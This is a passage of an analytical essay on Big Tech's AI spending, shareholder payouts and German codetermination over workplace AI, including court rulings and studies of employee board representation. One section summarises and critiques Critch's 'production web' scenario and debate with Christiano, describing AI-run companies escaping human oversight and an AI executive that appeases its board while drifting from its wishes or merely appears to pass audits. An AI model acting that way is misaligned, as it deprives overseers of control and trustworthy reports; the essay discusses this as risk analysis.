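Founders' control is also a weak explanation, for the same reason. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta in both years, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled Alphabet. Amazon has no controlling shareholder and plans to spend more than any of the others, and Microsoft, which also has none, plans to spend more than Meta. Control may still affect how a company responds when investors object. In October 2025, Meta's shares fell after it warned that its expenses would grow much faster in 2026, as the Associated Press' *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reported. A chief executive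 without voting control might worry that going ahead with the spending would lead to a proxy fight, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to win one.

Investors' beliefs fit the evidence better, though their enthusiasm has varied. In the same week that Meta's shares fell, Alphabet's rose even though it too announced higher capital spending, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rises on Sales Beat Fueled by Google Cloud Unit Growth* (2025). Alphabet could show that customers were already paying for its cloud and AI services. By July 2026 investors were less patient. Alphabet's revenue beat expectations, but its shares dipped as free cash flow turned negative and it raised its spending forecast, according to Kataria's *Alphabet postQ* (2026). That month, Murugaboopathy and Dogra reported in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (2026) that the investments were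 starting to show returns.

On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Too many things affect a single day's prices for us to infer what return investors expect. But investors bought Alphabet's new shares, which suggests they didn't think the company was wasting the money.

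Investors may be underestimating the cost of AI equipment. Mark Schilsky, a JPMorgan specialist, told clients in October that investors pay far more attention to earnings per share than to free cash flow. If a company spends $60 billion on equipment that lasts six years, free cash flow falls by $60 billion immediately, but profit falls by only about $10 billion a year because accountants spread the cost over the equipment's life. Investors who watch profit would see most of the expense in later years.

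Executives also have a reason to keep buying back shares because buybacks raise earnings per share by dividing the same profit among fewer shares. The bank ING estimates that buybacks added about 2 percent a year to Alphabet's earnings per share between the end of 2020 and 2025. Alphabet gave up that increase in order to invest, which suggests that shareholder pressure does not always take money out of companies.

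The most likely explanation is that managers expect high returns from AI, or fear losing their existing business to competitors if they don't invest. Enough investors share their view to keep financing them. Under the formula, the companies should then reinvest their profits, but only if these expectations are right. Suppose the four companies spend the full $740 billion on equipment that lasts six years. To earn 8 percent on it, they would need about $160 billion a year in cash beyond what they would have made without the equipment. The figure would be somewhat lower because some of the money goes to buildings, which last longer than chips.

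Jensen would ask whether all of this spending can earn the return investors require. His definition of free cash flow includes money that a company spends on projects that fall short of that return. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have no free cash flow left by the accountants' definition, but they have a great deal by Jensen's if much of their AI spending falls short. In that case, future economists may cite data centers as an example of wasteful investment, as Jensen cited oil exploration. Nobody can settle the question until the returns come in.

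### Critch's production web

Today's technology companies still promise shareholders an eventual return. In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch imagined companies that never stop reinvesting.

In the first version of Critch's story, technology companies sell software that analyzes a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated companies negotiate faster and increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, electricity and robot-built goods, until they need nothing from other companies. He calls this group the production web. Within a few years its members replace almost all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

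At first, people have little to complain about, because the web sells them plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and they have no antitrust case because antitrust law mainly covers harm to consumers. Even the boards no longer know whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity." Each company in effect maximizes production in its industry. By the time people realize this no longer serves them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

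Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In another version, banks automate to keep up, and countries that regulate strictly lose business to those that don't, then either loosen their rules or decline. In a much faster version, software organizations make deals by email and start running their own AI research within months.

Critch changed the details between stories to argue that competitive pressure to produce leads to the same ending whichever company or government takes a given step. He compared the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front. Correcting one company or AI system would therefore not be enough, so he recommended reducing the pressure itself and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

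The post is a set of stories rather than a forecast, and it gives no evidence that each step would follow from the one before. In the discussion below it, Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance of a broadly similar outcome this century, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until it causes human extinction.

### Why companies would stop paying their shareholders

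Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI systems on human feedback, questioned the story in the comments. He asked why any company would aim to maximize production if its AI systems serve its shareholders. Such a company could automate completely, trade with the rest of the web and produce just as efficiently, then hand over the proceeds when shareholders wanted them. He argued that we can infer from efficient investment how much the companies produce, but not what people eventually do with the results.

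Critch replied that competition favors organizations whose only plan is to acquire more resources. An organization that also cares about, say, people's relationships with their children has to spend something on that, so it grows more slowly. The constant-growth formula gives a sense of the difference. The companies below all start at the same size and earn 12 percent on whatever they reinvest.

| Share of profit reinvested | Yearly growth | Size after 30 years, compared with the start | Size relative to a company that reinvests everything |
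|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 30 times | 100% |
| 95% | 11.4% | 25.5 times | 85% |
| 50% | 6% | 5.7 times | 19% |

Critch is right that companies that reinvest all their profits come to make up most of the economy if the others pay out half. But after 30 years, a company that pays out half is still almost six times its original size, and its owners have received dividends throughout. Being small by comparison harms them only if the larger company can use its size against them, for example by buying up the land and energy they need, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The table also exaggerates the gap by keeping returns at 12 percent however large the companies become.

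Christiano thought the necessary payments would be small. In his example, someone who saves 95 percent in a world where the average is 99 percent loses about half of his share of the world's wealth by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his case. In a rich enough economy, a few percent of output could keep everyone safe and comfortable. He added that taxes already move far more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little. Critch agreed that supporting humanity would cost little in the long run, but worried that organizations that care only about power might quickly get ahead in the early period.

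His more persuasive answer concerned oversight. He imagined an AI chief executive that at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects it when it misjudges what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, and competitors drop theirs, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less well. Every board would prefer that they all keep the meetings, but they have no way to agree on this, and antitrust law makes such agreements risky.

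Christiano replied that a system like this does not serve its board. An AI has failed at the basic task of doing what its owners intend if it keeps directors content while moving further from what they want, or if it won't return shareholders' money when they ask for it. He saw that failure as the real danger in the story, and he did not assume companies would avoid it, because he thought many would be happy with systems that merely appeared to do a good job and passed their audits.

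Much of their dispute is therefore about what to call the problem and which research would best prevent it. Christiano showed that competition alone doesn't explain why companies would stop paying shareholders, because a company can compete hard and still hand over the proceeds later. Critch gave a plausible reason why boards might lose the ability to insist on those payments. Neither could show in 2021 how often boards would give up oversight to gain speed. The 2026 spending figures don't show this either, because people still approve the budgets.

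Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that the United States, its allies and China have invaded countries and regulated companies over much less than human extinction, and that AI advisers that truly served government leaders would warn them in time. This is a strong reply to the end of Critch's story, but a weaker one to the earlier stages, when goods are cheap and most voters are pleased.

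### Share value and what is good for shareholders

A commenter also challenged the assumption in Christiano's question that companies today aim to benefit their shareholders. The commenter argued that companies aim to maximize the value of their shares, which can leave the same shareholders worse off. A company might raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, by trapping her as a customer and then overcharging her, or by ruining a competitor whose shares she owns. Hart and Zingales make a similar distinction between market value and shareholders' welfare.

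The comment shows that a company could obey its board perfectly and still harm its owners. An AI chief executive told to maximize the share price would have no reason to avoid the pollution unless it expected fines or a boycott. But the comment doesn't explain why payments to shareholders would end. If investors believed a company would retain all its earnings forever, b would equal 1, the payout would be zero, and the shares would be worth nothing, even if the company owned many factories. Investors in Amazon have gone without dividends because they expect to profit eventually, if only by selling their shares to someone who expects payments later.

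A company that maximized the value of its shares would therefore never become part of Critch's production web. It might build data centers for decades, but it would have to return money to its owners once good investments ran out. Shareholders would also need the power to make it return the money, and the recent laws that help founders and limit shareholder suits weaken that power. People who own no shares would depend on taxes, wages or gifts even if every company paid out all it earned.

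## How German codetermination works when a company introduces AI

People who own no shares have almost no vote in a British or American company. Under German codetermination, employees of larger companies elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Employees in any workplace with at least five permanent employees can also elect a works council, which negotiates with the employer. Neither body can normally stop a company from replacing people with AI, but a works council can make the company delay the change, explain its plans and pay compensation.

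### Employees on the supervisory board

A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the company. The supervisory board appoints the managers for up to five years at a time, monitors them and can remove them for good cause. It may not run the company itself, but some types of transaction need its consent.

Employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in companies with more than 2,000. With 3,000 employees, the hypothetical insurer would have 12 supervisory directors, six elected by employees and six by shareholders.

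Suppose Option A (AI settles claims) needed the supervisory board's consent and the vote was tied, six to six. The board would vote again, and if that vote was tied too, the chair would have a second vote. Electing a chair takes a two-thirds majority, but if nobody gets one, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair. The shareholders' side can therefore win any vote if its members all vote the same way. The Federal Constitutional Court relied partly on this advantage in 1979, when it rejected a claim that equal representation violated shareholders' property rights.

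The second vote only breaks ties. If one shareholder representative abstained, the employees' side would win by six votes to five. The management board could then ask the shareholders' meeting to overrule the supervisory board, but this requires three-quarters of the votes cast. Managers have some reason to win over the employees' side beforehand, since few would want such a public fight.

Some companies have fewer employee representatives on their boards than their size suggests. At a mutual insurer, employees elect at most a third of the board, however large the company is. A firm can also become a European Company, a legal form available across the EU. If it does so while it has fewer than 500 employees, it can usually keep employees off its board as it grows.

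### The interest of the enterprise

Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act makes the management board responsible for running the company without specifying a goal. Under a 1937 Nazi statute, managers had to serve the business, its workforce and the common good of "people and Reich." Parliament dropped that wording in 1965. German courts and lawyers now usually say that the management and supervisory boards must both serve the *interest of the enterprise*. Germany's corporate governance code describes this as keeping the company in existence and creating lasting value, while taking account of shareholders, employees and others connected with the company. Listed companies must follow the code or explain why they don't.

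German lawyers disagree about what the phrase requires. On the most common view, managers weigh the different interests case by case, and none has automatic priority. Others give shareholders priority in the long run, arguing that shareholders bear the remaining risk and that labor law and codetermination already protect employees. Skeptics doubt that the phrase restricts managers much, and Bebchuk and Tallarita make the same objection to stakeholder duties in general.

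All sides agree that the company has to stay profitable. The insurer would earn $330 million a year under Option A and $312 million under Option B, in which handlers keep their jobs and work with AI. On the common view, its managers could choose Option B and say openly that keeping 400 jobs was worth giving up $18 million a year. A Delaware board could make the same choice but could not safely give that reason.

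But managers can't give the company's money away. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals of supervisory directors at Mannesmann, who had approved large bonuses for executives after Vodafone took the company over. The court held that a bonus harms the company if the company gains nothing from it. Option B would easily pass that test because the handlers would still be doing useful work.

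### Germany's business judgment rule

Section 93 of the same Act requires managers to act with the care of a prudent and conscientious manager. Since 2005 it has also contained a business judgment rule. Under this rule, a manager making a business decision does not breach the duty if she could reasonably believe that she was acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. The Federal Court of Justice had already accepted in 1997 that managers need wide discretion.

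On paper, the German rule is stricter than Delaware's in several ways. If the company sues, the manager must prove she met the standard. The company's articles can't waive her liability for carelessness in advance. If the company buys liability insurance for her, she must still pay at least 10 percent of any loss, up to a limit of at least one and a half times her fixed annual salary.

Lawsuits are still uncommon. The supervisory board normally decides whether to sue a manager. Shareholders need a court's permission to bring the claim themselves, and must own 1 percent of the company or shares with a nominal value of €100,000. Employees can't sue over a breach of this duty. A German court would therefore be about as unlikely as a Delaware one to punish the insurer's managers for choosing either option. But the rule protects only lawful decisions, so it would not cover managers who violated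 the works council's rights by introducing an AI system.

### What a works council can do about AI

The works council's powers come from the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English. Parliament added several references to AI to the act in 2021. The council's powers vary greatly by subject.

| Subject | What the employer must do | What the council can do |
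|---|---|---|
| Technology that can monitor employees, section 87(1) no. 6 | Get the council's consent first | Block it until a conciliation committee decides |
| Planned use of AI, section 90 | Inform and consult the council in good time | Comment and suggest changes, but not stop the plan |
| Expert help with AI, section 80(3) | Agree on an expert and pay the fee | Insist on having an expert, and bargain over who it is and what it costs |
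| Guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, section 95 | Get consent, even if AI helps write the guidelines | Block them until the committee decides |
| Training for employees whose skills no longer suffice, section 97(2) | Agree on the training | Have the committee decide |
| Major operational changes, sections 111 and 112 | Inform the council and try to reach agreement | Delay the change and bargain over it |
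| Compensation for such changes, section 112 | Agree on a social plan | Have the committee set the payments |

The conciliation committee has equal numbers of members from each side and an independent chair, who votes only to break a tie. The council may not call a strike, and its veto is temporary because the committee's decision on monitoring technology replaces the council's consent. But an employer that wants to start quickly has a strong reason to compromise.

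The right over monitoring matters most for AI. The statute covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees." Courts have long read this to include any device that could be used that way, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 the Federal Labor Court applied it to an Excel spreadsheet that recorded attendance. Most workplace AI keeps some record of who did what. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the industry association Bitkom, concludes that the right will regularly apply to AI systems and to software with AI components.

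Section 90, by contrast, requires the employer to explain how a planned system works and how it would affect employees, then listen to the council's suggestions. An employer that fails to inform the council can be fined up to €10,000.

The council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but the Act treats one as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that the employer therefore can't object that the council already knows enough. The two sides must still agree on the person, the scope of the work and the cost. If they can't agree, the council can ask a labor court to replace the employer's consent.

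Olaf Möllenkamp of the Lübeck labor court thinks the only practical effect of the clause on selection guidelines is that an employer can't escape codetermination by letting AI generate the criteria, even if the employer doesn't know what they are.

### The Hamburg decision on ChatGPT

The first known court ruling on a works council's rights over ChatGPT went against the council. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), published guidelines that allowed employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work through a web browser, with private accounts they paid for themselves. The group works council asked the Hamburg labor court for an interim order requiring the company to block ChatGPT.

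The court refused on January 16, 2024. Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, describe its reasoning on each right the council had invoked:

- **Conduct at work.** The guidelines concerned how employees do their jobs, which an employer may decide alone, rather than how they behave toward one another in the workplace.
- **Monitoring.** The company could not see into private accounts. Browser records might reveal who used ChatGPT, but a group agreement on browsers already covered those.
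- **Health.** The council had not shown a specific danger.
- **Planned use of AI.** Section 90 does apply to AI, but it provides only for information and consultation, so even a breach would not justify an order to block the tool.

Schulke and Papke expect a different result from the Hamburg decision if the company provides the accounts, because it could then have access to records of how employees use them. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a newsletter from Germany's trade union confederation, the DGB, reports that more than half of employees use AI at work, often through private accounts. Under the Hamburg court's reasoning, works councils would have little control over much of that use. The insurer could hardly run its claims department through private accounts, since it would have to connect the AI to its own records and payment system.

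### Later rulings

Two regional labor courts have since limited what councils can demand. In December 2024 the court for Hesse held that councils' right over monitoring technology does not extend to data protection. Gehrmann and colleagues note that councils often want an agreement to say where the employer stores personal data and when the employer deletes it. An employer can still agree to such terms, but under this ruling the council can't force it to.

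The second ruling bears directly on Option A. A railway company planned to merge departments and introduce new software, including AI, which would lead to dismissals and transfers. The works council wanted a single conciliation committee to deal with both the restructuring and the AI systems, but the Cologne regional labor court refused on August 31, 2026 (Albrecht 2026, *LAG Köln*).

The court reasoned that the committee has different powers over the two subjects. It can impose a decision on monitoring technology, but it can only mediate over whether to restructure, because the employer may go ahead without the council's consent if talks fail. If the committee dealt with both at once against one side's wishes, either side could use the binding decision about the software to force the restructuring through or prevent it. The court therefore put the restructuring talks first. It is not certain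 which AI systems the employer will introduce until those talks have succeeded or failed.

The ruling weakens the council's bargaining position but does not remove its rights over the software. The court thought the railway's AI systems would probably require codetermination later. An employer that dismissed its staff first might be left without either the staff or permission to switch the system on, so it may prefer to settle the dismissals and the software together voluntarily. Other regional courts could decide differently, and the Federal Labor Court can't hear an appeal in this type of case.

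### Option A at a German insurer

Suppose the insurer is a German stock corporation whose 3,000 employees all work at one site with a 21-member works council. The managers want to adopt Option A and dismiss the 400 claims handlers.

1. **Early plans.** The works council appoints a finance committee, which meets management once a month. Managers must tell it about plans to cut costs and what they would mean for staffing. The employees' representatives on the supervisory board may also hear about the plan, but both groups have to protect business secrets.
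2. **The AI system.** While the managers are still planning, they must explain to the works council how the system would work and whom it would affect. The council can bring in an AI expert at the insurer's expense.
3. **A counterproposal.** Section 92a lets the council suggest ways to save jobs, so it could propose Option B. The managers must discuss the proposal and give written reasons if they reject it.
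4. **Talks about the change.** The managers must try to agree with the council on whether, when and how to replace the handlers. If the two sides can't agree, either can ask the Federal Employment Agency to mediate and then go to the conciliation committee. If that fails as well, the insurer may proceed.
5. **The social plan.** The two sides also negotiate compensation. If they can't agree, the committee sets it.
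6. **Permission for the system.** If the insurer keeps 20 people to review the AI's decisions, the system could record how fast each of them works. The insurer then needs the council's consent, or a committee decision, before it switches the system on.
7. **Dismissals.** The insurer must consult the council about each of the 400 handlers and give its reasons. A dismissal without this step is void. The council has a week to object, for example because a handler could do another job after reasonable retraining. If she then sues, the insurer must usually keep employing her until the case ends, if she asks it to.

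The council can therefore stop the insurer from using the system on employees without agreed rules, but it can't stop the insurer from deciding to settle claims with software. Regional labor courts disagree about whether a council can get a court order against dismissals while the talks in step 4 continue.

If the insurer skipped those talks, dismissed handlers could sue for compensation of up to a year's pay each, or more for some older employees with long service. At $5,000 a month, a year's pay for all 400 would come to $24 million.

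### What the social plan pays for

A social plan compensates employees for harm the change causes, such as lost income, lost pension rights, moving expenses and longer journeys to work. When the conciliation committee writes the plan, it must consider each person's chances of finding another job and ensure that the payments don't endanger the company or its remaining jobs. It normally excludes anyone who turns down a reasonable job elsewhere in the company.

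The Act contains no formula, but negotiators often start from half a month's pay for each year of service. If the handlers earned $5,000 a month and had worked there for 12 years on average, each would receive about $30,000, and the plan would cost $12 million. Option A's $18 million yearly advantage over Option B would cover that cost in eight months, or in 16 months if the payments were twice as large. A board that looked several years ahead would still choose A if it considered only money.

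Delay can cost as much as the plan. Each month before Option A starts costs the insurer $2.5 million in savings, so six months of talks would cost $15 million. The insurer might therefore offer more to finish sooner, such as retraining 100 handlers for other departments or promising no dismissals for a year. The council's influence over Option A comes largely from how much delay costs the employer.

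If the insurer instead phased out the handlers' jobs as they left, it would have few dismissals to discuss and little lost income to compensate. It would still have to consult the council about its staffing plans and the AI system.

The council's right over monitoring is its strongest right over AI, but oddly, it applies more fully to a tool that helps employees than to one that replaces them. Under Option B, all 400 handlers would work with an AI system that could record every decision they made, so the council could block the system until both sides agreed on rules. Under a version of Option A with no human reviewers, there would be almost nobody left to monitor. A council that cared mainly about jobs would have good reason to agree quickly to the rules for Option B, since a long dispute would make Option A look more attractive.

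### Works agreements on AI

Many companies and councils settle their rules in a works agreement, a contract that binds the employer and applies directly to every employee it covers. Employees can't give up their rights under it unless the council agrees. A general framework agreement for AI is voluntary, because the council can force a decision only on subjects where the Act allows it.

Gehrmann and colleagues outline such a framework. It covers how the employer introduces and changes AI systems, the rights of affected employees, training, liability for mistakes, limits on monitoring, the council's right to check compliance, and a procedure for disputes. At the insurer, such an agreement might let managers see the claims team's overall error rate but not each handler's, and require a month's notice before the supplier's system takes on a new task.

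Companies rarely publish their agreements. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), an annotated model agreement from a research center in Bochum, names Deutsche Telekom as a well-documented example. Telekom combined a statement of principles on AI with a roadmap and an "agile" works agreement on IT, all from before 2025. An agreement that the two sides can adjust suits AI better than a fixed list of approved programs, because suppliers often change their models.

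Unions don't generally oppose AI. IG Metall's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide for works councils from the metalworkers' union, calls AI necessary to strengthen the German economy but warns of the risks for employees. Unions and employers disagree more about how much say councils should have. The DGB, the national union federation, wants councils involved earlier. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), from the employers' association Südwesttextil, calls on Parliament to narrow both the councils' right over monitoring technology and the rule on experts. In December 2026 the DGB and the national employers' federation, the BDA, agreed on a joint paper about AI's economic opportunities but not on codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

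### Germany, Delaware and Britain compared

Employment law accounts for many of the differences between the three systems. The table shows how each would treat Option A.

| Question | Delaware company in the US | British company | German company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests must the board serve? | Shareholders' | Shareholders', with regard to employees | The enterprise's, which includes employees' interests |
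| Who elects the board? | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders and employees elect half of the supervisory board each |
| What must happen before 400 dismissals? | Usually 60 days' notice if a whole department closes | Consultation for at least 45 days | Talks with the works council, with no fixed length |
| What must the company pay? | No severance pay under federal law | Redundancy pay under a fixed formula | A negotiated or imposed social plan |
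| Who sets the rules for AI that monitors staff? | The employer, within privacy and labor law | The employer, within privacy and labor law | The employer and works council together |
| Can employees' representatives veto the replacement? | No | No | No |

Like a German employer, a British employer must consult employees' representatives about ways to avoid the dismissals, with a view to reaching agreement. But in Britain no committee can set the compensation if the two sides fail to agree, and the representatives have no general right to block monitoring software.

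German and Delaware law differ most when a company is for sale. Under *Revlon*, a Delaware board selling the insurer for cash could not accept a lower bid to save the handlers' jobs. Germany's takeover law requires both boards of the target to act in the company's interest and to publish an opinion that covers the offer's likely effects on employees. The boards could therefore advise against a high bid from a buyer planning Option A. But each shareholder decides whether to sell, and many would take the higher price.

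German law gives shareholders more power over dividends than Delaware law does. A Delaware board alone decides whether to pay a dividend. In Germany, the two boards can normally keep up to half of the year's profit in the company, and the shareholders' meeting decides what to do with the rest. German managers may thus give more weight to employees when they adopt AI, but have less freedom to reinvest the savings against shareholders' wishes.

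Codetermination also does little for people outside the company. The insurer's customers elect nobody to the supervisory board and have no council. A works council can bargain over how closely the AI system monitors the employees who review claims, but it has no right to decide how generously the system settles claims. If refusing valid claims paid for higher wages or saved jobs, the employees' representatives might have a reason to accept the refusals.

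## What studies of codetermination show about jobs, investment and technology

German employees have substantial legal rights, but it is hard to tell how much those rights change what companies do. Companies with employee representatives tend to be larger and older than companies without them, so they might pay or invest more for reasons unrelated to representation. The best evidence comes from changes in the law that affected some companies but not other, similar ones.

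### The 1994 reform

Until 1994, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to let employees elect a third of its supervisory board. Parliament then dropped this requirement for corporations with up to 500 employees that registered on or after August 10, 1994. Older corporations had to keep their employee directors. The government had wanted to exempt older corporations too, while the opposition had wanted no exemption, so in late May they compromised by exempting only new ones.

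Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used that date to measure the effects of employee directors. They compared corporations registered in the two years before it with those registered in the two years after. The two groups were of similar age and faced the same economy, but normally only the older group had employees on the board. To account for the small age difference, they also looked at limited liability companies from the same years, whose rules had not changed. For example, if older limited liability companies also paid more than newer ones, age would be a likelier explanation for the higher pay than board seats.

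The comparison would be misleading if many owners had delayed registering to escape the requirement. They had little time to do so, and registrations did not jump after August 10. Owners of older corporations also couldn't escape it by re-registering the business as a new one. A few older corporations were exempt because one family owned them entirely, and a few newer ones needed employee directors because they grew past 500 employees. The study therefore probably understates the effect of board seats slightly.

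### The hold-up problem

In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that employees who gained power over a company would start "eating it up," and that investors would stop supplying capital. Economists call the underlying idea the hold-up problem. Once a company has bought equipment, its employees can bargain for a share of what the equipment earns, and the company can recover its money only by selling the equipment at a loss. Owners who foresee this will invest only when they expect enough to cover the employees' share too. In the model that Jäger and colleagues use, one more investment is worthwhile only if it earns at least:

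*c + (c − c′) × φ ÷ (1 − φ)*

where:

- **c** is what the investment costs.
- **c′** is what the company could resell it for.
- **φ** is the share of the surplus that employees can bargain for, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer could spend $10 million on software to help its claims handlers, and the handlers could bargain for 20 percent of the surplus. If the insurer could resell the software for $5 million, the software would need to earn $11.25 million for the insurer to break even. With no resale value, it would need to earn $12.5 million. AI systems built around one company's records are hard to resell, so hold-up should discourage investment in them more than investment in assets such as office buildings.

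### Pay, investment and outsourcing

The theory assumes that employee directors increase φ, but Jäger and colleagues found little evidence that they do. Pay was 0.4 to 2.3 percent higher in corporations with employee directors, a difference that could be due to chance, and the main comparisons made an effect above 4 percent unlikely. In corporations without employee directors, 10 percent more output per employee was associated with about 0.7 percent higher pay, almost the same as in corporations with them.

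If anything, investment was higher in corporations with employee directors, which had 56 to 80 percent more fixed assets (such as buildings, machinery and patents) per employee. These estimates are very imprecise, and the difference in total fixed assets could be due to chance. Studies that can detect only very large effects tend to exaggerate them, so the true increase is probably smaller. But the results make a large fall in investment per employee unlikely.

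The evidence on outsourcing has weakened. In an earlier version of the study, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) reported that corporations with employee directors produced a larger share of their sales revenue in-house. The share was 43 percent at corporations without employee directors and 16 percentage points higher at those with them. The 2020 version used a smaller set of financial data and found no clear difference.

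### Employee voice and accumulation

If the result for fixed assets is right, employee directors may increase capital accumulation rather than restrain it. Employees benefit when a company invests in keeping their workplace competitive, but those who own no shares gain nothing from a dividend. Berthold Huber, an employee representative on Siemens's supervisory board, described the aim as the "long-term safeguarding of the company through investments and innovations."

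Another, less flattering explanation is that managers often want to run a larger company, and employee directors may help them keep money that shareholders would rather have as dividends. The study had no data on dividends, so it could not test this.

At the insurer, employee directors who failed to stop Option A (AI settles claims) might still want the $30 million a year to go into a new line of insurance that needs staff. The company would build up more capital because employees had a say. The effect on employees would depend on what the company bought, since new equipment can replace people or make them more productive. In the 1994 comparison, corporations with employee directors did not employ fewer people, so their extra equipment does not seem to have replaced staff overall.

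National data don't confirm that employee voice raises investment. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) examined ten reforms that introduced or extended codetermination in European countries between 1960 and 2019, comparing each country with a weighted mix of others that had followed a similar path beforehand. Investment did not clearly rise or fall over the next ten years, and neither did wage growth or labor's share of income. But these estimates are also imprecise, and governments often passed the reforms during crises and alongside other changes.

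### Finland and France

In 1991 Finland gave employees a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Each company could negotiate the form with its staff, and most set up an advisory council. If the two sides couldn't agree, employees could claim 20 percent of the seats on a board or management group that the company chose. The reform is therefore mostly a test of better communication rather than of votes. By spring 1992, about 81 percent of companies just above the threshold had representation or planned to introduce it.

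Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies above and below the threshold before and after the law. Output per employee rose by about 7 percent more in the companies the law covered. Their employees' yearly risk of losing a job without moving straight to another fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14 percent. The representatives had no formal role in layoffs, but they may have persuaded managers to find other savings.

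In a company the size of the insurer, a fall of 2 percentage points would mean about 60 fewer people losing their jobs each year. But Finland was in a deep recession at the time, and in a recession employees can sometimes save jobs by accepting shorter hours until sales recover. This wouldn't work the same way for claims handlers whose work software can do more cheaply, because the software would still be cheaper after sales recovered.

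A 2015 French law required companies with at least 1,000 employees to put one or two employee representatives on their boards. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) compared companies just above and below that size. Stricter rules on mass dismissals already applied at the same threshold, so the study looked at how the gap between the two groups changed after 2015.

| Reform | What employees gained or kept | Pay | Job security | Investment |
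|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1994 | A third of the supervisory board | No clear effect | No clear effect on turnover | More fixed assets per employee, but very imprecise |
| Finland, 1991 | Usually an advisory council | Up about 1.6%, possibly by chance | Yearly risk of losing a job down about 2 points | No sign of a fall |
| France, 2015 | One or two board seats | No clear effect | Share of staff on fixed-term contracts down about 1 to 2 points | No clear effect overall |

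French service companies also seem to have shifted investment toward intangible assets, though the effect was clear in only some of the tests. Such a shift would matter for AI because intangible assets include software, but they include other things too.

### Works councils and new technology

None of these three studies measured how quickly companies adopted new technology. The evidence on that question is correlational and mixed.

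Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found that among more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives made more use of robots and other advanced digital tools and were more likely to use AI software for analyzing data. According to an earlier version, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), workplaces with representatives also had more training and more changes to how work was done, and there was no evidence of job losses. The first version, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), describes the link with robots as a conditional correlation. The link remains after controlling for other differences recorded in the survey, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

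German surveys look less favorable. In 2016, workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than otherwise similar workplaces without one. But works councils seemed to encourage new technology where many employees did physically demanding work. Stettes's *Areas of Conflict and the Role of Works Councils* reports a 2022 company survey by the German Economic Institute, which has close ties to employers. Companies with and without employee representation did not differ significantly in the number of digital technologies they used.

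Differences in law could explain part of this disagreement. German works councils can block monitoring technology until a committee decides, while representatives in many other countries can only demand information and consultation. But the 2022 survey was also German and found no difference, so how researchers choose workplaces and count technologies probably matters too.

It is also hard to tell whether works councils affect automation. Employees may elect a council because managers have announced plans to automate. Large workplaces are also more likely both to have a council and to buy robots. The surveys adjust for size but cannot fully adjust for managers' plans.

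The 2016 result for physically demanding work suggests that works councils respond to what a technology would do for employees. A machine that lifts heavy parts, for example, reduces the strain on their backs. The insurer's handlers don't do physically demanding work, but they might welcome software that retypes documents for them and oppose software that decides claims.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues reported in 2021 that industrial robots had reduced manufacturing employment in Germany, but that new service jobs had made up for the loss. Existing employees tended to stay with their employers and take on new tasks, while the harm fell mostly on young people entering the labor market. Works councils could contribute to this pattern, since they represent current staff, not people the company might have hired. But the study did not isolate the effect of codetermination, and strong unions or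 a shortage of skilled workers could also explain the pattern.

All of this evidence predates the widespread use of generative AI in business, so it cannot settle how works councils affect AI adoption today. Researchers could study this by comparing how German workplaces with just under and just over 200 employees introduce AI. The workplaces would be much alike, but a works council is entitled to its first full-time member at 200 employees, so councils above that threshold would have more time to negotiate.

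### Why the effects are small

The simplest explanation is that employee directors have too few votes, since shareholders' representatives can outvote them even where employees hold half the seats. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* adds that employee representatives often defer to shareholders' representatives because employees also benefit when the company does well. In a Finnish survey cited in the 2021 review by Jäger and colleagues, fewer than 5 percent of employees' board representatives thought they could affect strategy. About 15 percent thought they could affect pay, and 30 percent working conditions.

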